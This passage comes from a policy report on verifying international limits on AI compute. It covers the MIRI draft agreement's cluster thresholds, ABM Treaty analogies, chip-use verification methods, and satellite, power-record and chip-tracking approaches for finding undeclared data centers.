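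National authorities would find the smaller clusters. They could search sales records, interview technicians who build data centers, send police to look for hidden chips, and require owners to report their clusters. Inspectors from the Coalition Technical Body, which the agreement would create, would monitor this process. The United States and China would also run their own checks, including satellite surveillance and other intelligence gathering.

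MIRI's researchers expect large sites to be the easiest to find. They say a data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and companies often announce where they are building. Scher notes that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them need as much as a medium or large town. The researchers think intelligence agencies could probably also find sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are judgments rather than test results, and the draft covers clusters much smaller than those its drafters are confident of finding from outside.

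The draft would close part of that gap by tracking new chips from the factory to their installation at a declared site. Scher cautiously estimates that about three factories in the world make the main processor component of all AI chips. Existing chips are harder to track. A government could deliberately search its own territory poorly, and MIRI's researchers accept that foreign inspectors watching the search might not notice. They would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections of suspicious sites to uncover a secret project.

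They also considered a gradual start, with countries declaring every site above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and every site above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would match the agencies' growing ability to search, but would also give a cheating government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

The draft does not require data centers to be far from cities. According to the draft, governments could probably shut one down without much harm to people nearby, and many data centers are already near cities. The draft acknowledges that another agreement might treat these buildings as military facilities.

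### How the definition has changed

The threshold was eight H100-equivalents when Scher gave his talk in August 2025. The November draft doubled it to 16. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* then added a memory limit in April 2026. A cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

The new test targets a developer who spreads thousands of chips across many small sites, keeps each site below the threshold, and trains one model over the internet. The draft already banned this, because it counts chips that do a job together as one cluster. But if inspectors found one of the sites, its owner could claim that the site wasn't connected to any others.

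A limit on speed alone let such a developer put many slower chips at each site. Nvidia's older A100, for example, has a little under a third of an H100's speed but the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Fifty A100s stayed under the limit on speed, although together they had 4,000 gigabytes of memory. The memory limit allows only 16 A100s.

MIRI says the change closes the loophole because secretly training a frontier-scale model this way would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger scales than anyone has tried. Even if they are right, the loophole would not be fully closed, since a developer willing to pay twice as much could still try. MIRI's better argument is that the network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and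 somebody would probably report it.

### Transparency and remote sites in *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from a more pessimistic view of treaties. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They argue that without verification, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

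"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on deterrence. If one country seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case with missile strikes on data centers. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expected such an attack, none would have much reason to try for dominance.

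Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend transparency because a government relying only on spies might misread an ordinary data center as a threat. If rivals could inspect each other's projects, they could tell a bid for dominance from a site that runs consumer services, and leave the consumer site alone. The strategy also suggests that AI systems could do some of the inspecting, by examining the code at a site and reporting whether the project was following agreed rules without revealing the owner's secrets.

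The same fear of attack leads them to recommend building large data centers in remote places. They call this "city avoidance" and compare it to the Cold War practice of putting missile silos far from large populations. MIRI's drafters reached the opposite conclusion because they expect that governments could shut down a data center without much harm to the surrounding area. If missile strikes are a serious possibility, remote sites make more sense. But moving existing data centers would be very expensive, so the advice is more useful for new ones.

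*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the ABM Treaty as an example of rivals agreeing to stay vulnerable to each other. Just as neither side in 1972 could be allowed a defense that would stop the other's missiles, neither side in the AI version could be allowed to make its projects safe from sabotage. American officials had similarly wanted few radar complexes around Moscow because a small number would be easier to destroy. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not propose copying the treaty's limit on the number of sites.

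### Pooling frontier compute

Some advocates want countries to develop frontier AI together in shared facilities, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the idea to the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and says a CERN for AI has attracted less interest from policymakers than a purely American project.

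In one version, an international organization would control most frontier compute in a small number of secure facilities. It would prevent any AI above an agreed level of ability from being built or run elsewhere. Both the organization and each member country could stop dangerous work, partly to keep the organization from using its position to dominate members. An earlier plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium also called for central international control.

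Supporters think pooling data centers in shared facilities would reduce both the incentive to race and the number of places to inspect. A country that only declares its data centers still owns them and could use them against its rivals if the agreement collapsed. With a shared facility, each country would have less to use, though the host country could still seize the facility.

A single national project would also concentrate compute, but without limiting anyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an American version in which the government sends AI chips to a compound in the desert, with the stated aim of building superintelligence first. They object that China could easily watch the compound by satellite, would see it as a threat and might attack it. A site that is easy to see would help inspectors under a cooperative agreement, but in a race it would also be easier to attack.

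Of these proposals, only pooling would clearly limit the number of sites:

| Arrangement | Limit on number of sites | Rule about location | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Two per country, then one | Around the capital or a missile field | Prevent a nationwide defense |
| MIRI draft agreement | None | Any declared site | Check what chips are doing |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | None | Large data centers far from cities | Make deterrence safer |
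| Pooled facilities | "A few", with no agreed number | Sites run by an international body | Put frontier AI under shared control |

A country could have 500 declared data centers and still comply with the MIRI draft if it let inspectors monitor all of them. No published proposal appears to use Article III of the ABM Treaty as a model for limiting AI sites.

### An illustration of Article III for compute

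The clauses below illustrate what such a limit might look like. No one has proposed them. The numbers are placeholders, except for the threshold for small clusters, which comes from the MIRI draft.

| Subject | Illustrative clause for compute | Counterpart in the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location | Each country may have two compute areas, each a circle with a 5-kilometer radius around a point it declares | Article III: two deployment areas with a 150-kilometer radius |
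| Capacity | Each area may hold up to 100,000 H100-equivalents and draw up to 150 megawatts | Article III: up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each area |
| Parts that count | AI chips count whether they are running, in storage, under repair or awaiting installation | Article II: components count when operational, under construction, in testing, under repair or mothballed |
| Ban elsewhere | No country may have a cluster outside its areas with more than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | Article III: no ABM systems outside the deployment areas |
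| Testing | Chip factories may run up to 1,000 H100-equivalents to test their products | Article IV: up to 15 launchers at test ranges |
| Satellites | Neither country may interfere with the other's satellites or newly cover power and cooling equipment to hide it | Article XII: no interference and no deliberate concealment |

The areas are much smaller than in 1972 because a circle with a 150-kilometer radius could contain dozens of large data centers. A circle with a 5-kilometer radius covers about 79 square kilometers, enough for a very large campus and its power supply. The rule that kept the two deployment areas 1,300 kilometers apart has no obvious counterpart, because data centers do not defend the territory around them.

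Counting capacity in H100-equivalents avoids a problem with Article VII, which let each side replace old equipment with better equipment. If a new chip were five times as fast as an H100, it would count as five. The limit on electricity would not by itself stop capacity from growing through upgrades, because newer chips perform more operations with the same power, but outsiders have some chance of estimating electricity use.

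The rule on stored chips is stricter than the 1972 rule on interceptors, which did not cover spares in a depot. Spare interceptors could not create a new defense without large radars, but stored chips could quickly be installed in an existing building. The ban on clusters would also cover stored chips, since chips in the same place count as a cluster even if they aren't connected.

Choosing the capacity limit would be hard. At 40 percent of top speed, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 350 times the MIRI draft's limit for one training run. Keeping a 100-day run below that limit by capping hardware alone would mean allowing only about 290 chips per area. A country with two such areas would have fewer than 600 chips in its large clusters, far too few to run AI services for its population. A limit high enough to allow those services would also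 allow the training that MIRI wants to stop, unless inspectors could tell the two kinds of work apart.

The satellite clause would also be less useful than it was in 1972, because analysts could count launchers around Moscow from satellite photographs but could not count chips inside a building that way. The illustrative agreement would therefore need a clause that the ABM Treaty did not have, requiring each country to report its chips and let inspectors go inside to count them.

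## The case that data centers cannot be counted and capped

Some critics think counting chips would be pointless even if inspectors could enter every data center. In their view, AI is not a kind of weapon, so a method that worked for missile launchers does not suit it. They also expect that China would break any agreement while the United States kept it.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make both arguments in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy published in July. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They oppose AI arms control in general and do not discuss a limit on sites, but their objections would apply to such a limit.

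### A technology with many uses

Many arms control treaties work by what Dodge and Hochberg call "count-and-cap". The parties agree on a maximum number of weapons, and each then counts the other's. Dodge and Hochberg say that applying this to AI is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability that businesses, scientists and armies all use. The same model could write a legal brief in the morning, draft a phishing campaign at noon and help design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They argue that countries really compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and that none of these suits inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.)

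The example shows that counting equipment cannot separate good uses from bad ones, not that the equipment cannot be counted. A country with fewer chips has less computing time for both legal briefs and phishing, so a cap on chips would still limit what it could do. The objection is better evidence that a cap would restrict useful work than that a cap would be impossible.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on tracking hardware. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools for making them and access to them over the cloud. They admit that current controls have gaps. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. If governments could track chips well enough to keep them from a rival,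 they could do some of the tracking that an agreement would need. Export controls have the advantage of not requiring the rival's consent.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat on a treaty. They say that American law would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it secretly continued. They infer China's intentions largely from its record on trade agreements. They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

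The ABM Treaty's history partly supports these critics, because the Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar in a forbidden place and denied the violation for six years. But the American government accused the Soviets publicly, declared in 1988 that further nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the radar was gone, and eventually got its way. A treaty that only one side obeys is bad for that side, but the other side gains from cheating only if its cheating is missed or ignored. The critics' case therefore depends largely on their further claim that verification is almost impossible against a hostile government.

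### Knowing where a data center is and knowing what it does

An interceptor silo near Moscow had one use. American analysts struggled to identify the launch sites near Tallinn and the radar near Krasnoyarsk, but the equipment's physical features helped them work out its purpose. The chips in a data center might answer customers' questions one day and analyze intercepted messages the next, then spend three months on a prohibited training run, and the building would look much the same from above throughout. Vaynman and Volpe consider arms control least promising for technologies like these chips, which have many uses that outsiders cannot easily tell apart.

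*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) supports verification but calls the step from finding a data center to learning what its owner does with it "a large leap".

An agreement that capped only the number of chips would not require that inference. But a cap high enough to serve a country's ordinary users would also leave owners enough chips for prohibited training, so somebody would have to check how the owners used them.

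### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that the access needed for such checks would also expose secrets. He takes this problem from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), which asks why countries spend so much on weapons when an agreement to build fewer could leave both sides better off.

The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a government could remove the fear by letting its rival's inspectors look everywhere. To explain why governments refuse, they build a mathematical model in which one country might secretly arm and a rival watches it. The rival offers a reward for keeping to the agreement, which the first country loses if the rival catches it cheating or if it finishes the new weapon, which everyone then sees. Leaving out the model's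 discount for future payoffs, the country has no reason to cheat if:

chance of losing the reward × value of the reward ≥ chance of finishing the weapon × gain from having it − cost of trying

Suppose the reward is worth 20, the weapon is worth 100, trying to build it costs 2, and the country has a 10 percent chance of finishing it in any one period. Cheating is worth 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8, so deterring it requires at least an 8/20, or 40 percent, chance of losing the reward. Finishing the weapon accounts for 10 points of that, so the rival must supply the other 30 by catching at least one in three unfinished attempts.

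If the chance of finishing doubles to 20 percent and nothing else changes, cheating is worth 18, and the chance of losing the reward must be 90 percent, so the rival has to catch seven out of eight unfinished attempts. This is why slow construction helped the ABM Treaty so much. A large radar took years to build, but a developer can complete a frontier training run in months, so monitors would have to be much better at catching one in time.

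Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on them a "closed" deal, and they include the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969 to 1972 in this group. Otherwise, the country being monitored can accept an "open" deal and let inspectors in. But inspectors may also notice things that would help their government in a war, such as weak defenses or the location of a command post. An open deal is therefore possible only if some level of access reveals enough to reassure the rival without revealing so much that the rival is tempted to attack or build up its own forces.

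In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections expose no other secrets, however tempting it is to cheat. The obstacle is that governments keep other secrets in the same places as the things inspectors need to see.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programs also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this conflict between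 opening sites to inspectors and keeping Saddam safe. That is harder to establish, because nobody can know how Washington would have responded to full access.

They also describe a case in which negotiators solved the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials then realized they could not accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors into plants that held military secrets. The 1987 treaty instead allowed close monitoring of a single missile factory on each side. At the Soviet plant, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

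### What an AI inspector might learn

Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute. To check a declaration, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. From this they could also learn how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, which sites do military work, and how a leading developer trains its models.

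Limiting inspectors to brief reports would not entirely solve the problem. Over many months, even reports that a site was following the rules could reveal how often a developer ran experiments. An analyst could learn more by combining the reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. The inspected government would also have to worry about what better AI systems might later extract from stored records.

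Daley expects fear of espionage and doubt about compliance to reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage shares less, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement point to that doubt and demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better monitoring technology could make agreement harder because it would also improve spying.

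There has been no AI agreement to test this prediction. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the Americans reduced their demands for access, and both governments signed. But those negotiators only had to distinguish types of missile, which is easier than distinguishing training runs.

### Six ways to check what chips are doing

The main reply to the critics is chip-use verification, and Baker and colleagues give a detailed account of how it could work. Their study is a RAND working paper from July 2025 that had not yet gone through peer review. It covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. To be confident that a country was following the rules, inspectors would have to establish that:

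- the chips really did the work their owner declared;
- the declared models, data and code followed the rules;
- the declared data centers did no large-scale undeclared work;
- the country had no large hidden clusters.

A cheating government would choose whichever of these was easiest to fake or hide, so the system would be about as reliable as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four points by itself, so if one failed, the others might still catch a violation.

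| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the code, data and models they run | Needs development, and owners might have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development, and the strongest version requires redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and other physical signs, while trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Needs development, including better ways to interpret the measurements |
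| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use for other agreements |

The last three methods depend on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a government could give secret work to a small, loyal team, which would need even fewer people if AI systems could do more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it unclear how reliable these methods are.

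They think governments could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Security features in chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. MIRI's researchers thought chips able to report their own activity reliably were two to five years away.

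Analog sensors and network taps avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a certain model and hands over copies saved during training. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies at random and repeat the training between them on a computer that both sides trust. If they get nearly the same result, that part of the declaration is probably true. Power meters then help them estimate the site's total computing. If the declared work accounts for only 60 percent of it, the owner has to explain the rest.

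The hard part is estimating how much computing a data center does from the power it uses. Depending on the job, a chip may do between less than 1 percent and about 90 percent of the calculations it is capable of, and no simple formula relates that share to the electricity it draws. An owner could also inflate the declared work with calculations the chips never performed.

Small errors matter at large sites. If a country had a million declared H100s and inspectors could account for their work to within 2 percent, it could divert 20,000 chips without inspectors noticing. At 40 percent of top speed, those chips would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly 70 times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors and taps are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, and the MIRI draft could tolerate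 very little.

To protect the owner's secrets, inspectors could examine its data in what Baker and colleagues call a "trusted cluster". The inspecting side would supply and run the computers, which could take in a great deal of information. The owner would control everything that left the room, and only a short answer, such as pass or fail, would come out. The 1987 missile sensor worked in much the same way. Another technique, Confidential Computing, uses chip security features to let two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. The pilot showed that the technique can work between willing partners, but a hostile government would try much harder to break it.

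Satellite images have only a supporting role in this plan. Chip-use verification would require a government to accept monitoring devices on its servers, computers run by its rival, and interviews with its engineers. These measures are much closer to nuclear inspections than to verification under the ABM Treaty, and Baker and colleagues adapted their four points from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses.

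### Who would do the inspecting

Past treaties offer some guidance on how to organize such a system. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published their analysis in June 2026, after a two-day research event.

In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organization about 47 percent of the time. Those organizations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. All ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national technical means, like the one in the ABM Treaty, were in two-country treaties.

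Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose an international AI inspectorate that would watch data centers continuously, using records of electricity use, chip exports and the like, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. The database is good evidence of what governments have accepted, but it does not show how well the arrangements worked. Automatic inspections would also need a reliable warning sign, which power measurements do not yet provide.

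They identify three ways in which AI differs from earlier cases:

- **Civilian use.** Chemical weapons inspectors can ask whether a site contains sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous, and the chips that trained it might also train medical models.
- **Staffing.** International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
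- **Speed.** Chemical weapons inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997. AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising theirs.

Governments could solve the staffing problem with money. Civilian use is a harder problem, though a rule about the size of a training run would spare inspectors from judging whether each model was dangerous.

### A test of whether inspectors can check use without learning secrets

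Much of this disagreement is about technology, so a realistic trial could settle part of it. Daley wants researchers to measure how much a monitoring system reveals when inspectors query it repeatedly and combine the results with other information. Baker and colleagues want skilled attackers, possibly from intelligence agencies, to try to defeat each method.

A trial could combine the two ideas. One team would run a large cluster on ordinary work and sometimes hide a prohibited training run in it. A second team would try to catch the hidden runs. A third would take everything the monitors had collected over several months, add satellite images and other outside information, and try to discover the developer's methods and the site's military work.

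The system would pass if the monitors reliably caught hidden runs before they finished and the third team learned almost nothing beyond whether the site had followed the rules. The monitors must catch a run before it finishes because, as Daley points out, detection gives no warning once someone has trained and copied a model. If the monitors could succeed only by collecting enough data for the third team to succeed too, Daley's objection would be right for that system.

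Nobody has yet passed a test this demanding. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but calls success against a hostile state "conjecture". Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no work.

Even a successful trial would leave governments to decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Scientists could estimate how often they would mistake an earthquake for an explosion, but neither number followed from their measurements. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required inspections.

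## Could an undeclared data center be found?

Inspectors can check only the data centers they know about. If an agreement limited each country to a few declared sites, its rivals would also want evidence that no other sites existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, American analysts got much of their evidence of this kind about Soviet missile defenses from satellites. Researchers have since used satellites to study AI data centers, but mostly ones whose owners had already announced them.

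### Two known sites seen from orbit

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines ordinary daylight photographs of two large sites, one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and the other Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. Some of the pictures came from a free European service in which each pixel covers 10 meters of ground. Others were sharp enough to show individual machines beside the buildings, which takes a resolution of about 50 centimeters.

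In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground at Ajman on a 100-megawatt data center covering 100,000 square meters. An image from the previous day shows the site's outline and freshly disturbed earth, so the claim was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and builders were still putting up steel in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the project also fell behind schedule. Khazna first promised to open the data center by September 2025, and later said the first phase would end in December 2026.

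Colossus was already running, so the analyst used an image from October 2025 to identify its equipment. The image showed three electrical substations. The local utility had said that one would have a capacity of 150 megawatts, and another was about the same size, so its capacity was probably similar. The utility later gave figures of 142 and 150 megawatts for the two, so the estimate was good, but it relied on a number the utility had already published.

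The same site shows that pictures can expose a broken rule. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and the October satellite image shows 12. Counting the turbines was much like counting launchers around Moscow, because the limit was a number, the turbines stood outdoors and their location was known.

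None of the images shows the chips, their racks or any indoor cooling machinery. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may reveal the planned rack layout, but an analyst who misses that stage loses the chance to see it. Once a data center is running, its exterior hardly changes, and cars in the parking lot show only that people are at work.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment gives some idea of how much power the site can use. The research organization Epoch AI relies on this in its Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database launched in November 2025. Its analysts count the cooling towers and chillers in satellite images and apply typical industry figures for how much heat each can remove. They combine the result with permits and company statements to estimate the site's power, computing capacity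 and cost.

A site with 50 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat can run about 100 megawatts of equipment. It may use much less power, because some chillers could be spares and nobody can tell from orbit how fast the fans are turning.

For Colossus, the method gives a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which is from a third below the published capacity of 300 to two-thirds above it. If a treaty capped each site at 150 megawatts, an error of that size would make it hard to accuse an owner who had built 200. The method may not work on some Amazon data centers, because they show no clear cooling equipment. The study is also not a fully independent check, because its author had worked on Epoch's database.

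Images alone are not enough to count the chips in a data center. At Colossus 2, a newer xAI site, Epoch's researchers saw that the turbines looked connected and the battery building looked complete. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes their conclusion, based on the images and Musk's earlier posts, that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operating. In September 2026, Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. The images were good evidence that the power was ready, but an owner breaking a treaty would not post the number of chips.

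### Searching for a site nobody has announced

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that daylight images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. Even a very large one may look too much like other industrial buildings for analysts to recognize it unless they already know where it is. But in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, say they think satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s.

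Their main evidence is a test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers. It recognized every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The largest it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier can recognize data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

Cooling gives a physical reason to expect a change somewhere in that range. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of tall towers beside such a small building is unusual. Smaller data centers can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

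The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a country had a million large buildings and a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to investigate 1,000 false leads, perhaps to find one real site.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data center. If a government were trying to, they could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

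Heat sensors might make undeclared data centers easier to find. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising because computing equipment gives off heat that is hard to mask. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can take such images at a resolution of 3.5 meters, fine enough that hot buildings and equipment would probably stand out. More research is needed to determine how well this would work in a search for data centers.

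Even if a search found every data center, analysts would still have to establish which ones held AI chips, because a large AI data center resembles other data centers. The Americans did not have this problem with launch silos. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Most do other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a figure of more than 80 percent for the share of data-center electricity that went to uses other than AI.

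### What electricity records add

Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. A data center's demand is high and nearly constant, so it stands out in a utility's records. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories have the same pattern. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, and the largest can draw 500 megawatts. Power records can shorten a list of suspected sites but rarely identify a data center by themselves. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation, or spies, to get the records.

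Smaller sites are much harder to detect by their power use. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would be enough to reveal it. They note that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, the same computing would need about 1.5 megawatts, a quarter as much.

### What owners announce

Many owners announce their data centers, so analysts don't have to search for them. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) assembled a public dataset of 775 data-center projects outside the United States, with more than 20 facts about each, including the year it was announced, the amount invested and the operator's nationality. American companies operate 48 percent of the projects, weighted by investment. The American government could therefore ask these companies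 about many foreign sites instead of photographing them, though this would be least useful for a site that a rival government ran itself.

Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and call their result an initial estimate. An announced budget does not show which chips the owner bought or whether they have arrived. Ajman shows that an announcement can also be wrong about construction progress. A list of public projects cannot include those kept secret by their owners, which is a bigger limitation for a treaty.

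### Following the chips instead of the buildings

Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, recommend concentrating on chips, because few factories make them and because chips are closer than buildings to what a treaty would be meant to control. Countries would first declare their chips and let inspectors count them. Security cameras would then show whether any chips left the building.

New chips could also show where they are by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time can be at most 150 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Its location reports would be worthless if somebody extracted the key, which is a real danger because current chips have weak security.

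According to figures from Epoch that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world already has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to their owners. Another 1.1 million were in China, with no owner identified. Epoch has matched far fewer chips to a building. Its map of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of all the chips, or about three million. The map covers only large sites with good public records, so governments could certainly locate more.

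Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because it is about five times the 200,000 chips in Colossus.

Sales records are weakest for smuggled chips, which matter most here. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that were publicly alleged to have gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025, equal to about a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made itself. Prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher, because some smuggling, and probably most, goes undetected. If all 300,000 could work together for 100 days at 40 percent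 of their top speed, they would perform about 10^27 operations, roughly 1,000 times the MIRI draft's limit for one training run.

Governments can watch the chip trade more closely. American authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in some AI chip shipments, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs records to look for countries that import far more chips than their declared sites need, and requiring banks to report unusual purchases. The State Department already checks some buyers of American arms before and after delivery, under a program called Blue Lantern.

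### Builders, suppliers and informants

A data center also needs people and specialized equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that the equipment's suppliers keep documents, which could reveal an undeclared site. They also suggest comparing a building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms.

Employees, contractors and neighbors may notice signs of an undeclared data center. Wasil and colleagues propose paying for verified information and regularly interviewing employees in person, which gives those who want to talk a chance to do so. They cite a 2016 case in which three informants revealed that the investment firm Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The firm paid $415 million in a settlement, and the informants received $83 million. American law protected those informants, but an engineer on a secret government project would be taking a much greater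 risk. The case is therefore better evidence about companies than about hostile states.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that human sources will become more important as AI spreads. AI would make technical spying cheap, flood governments with false information and perhaps make electronic communications less secure. The forecast concerns espionage in general, but it is a reason not to assume sensors will replace informants.

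### How much could stay hidden

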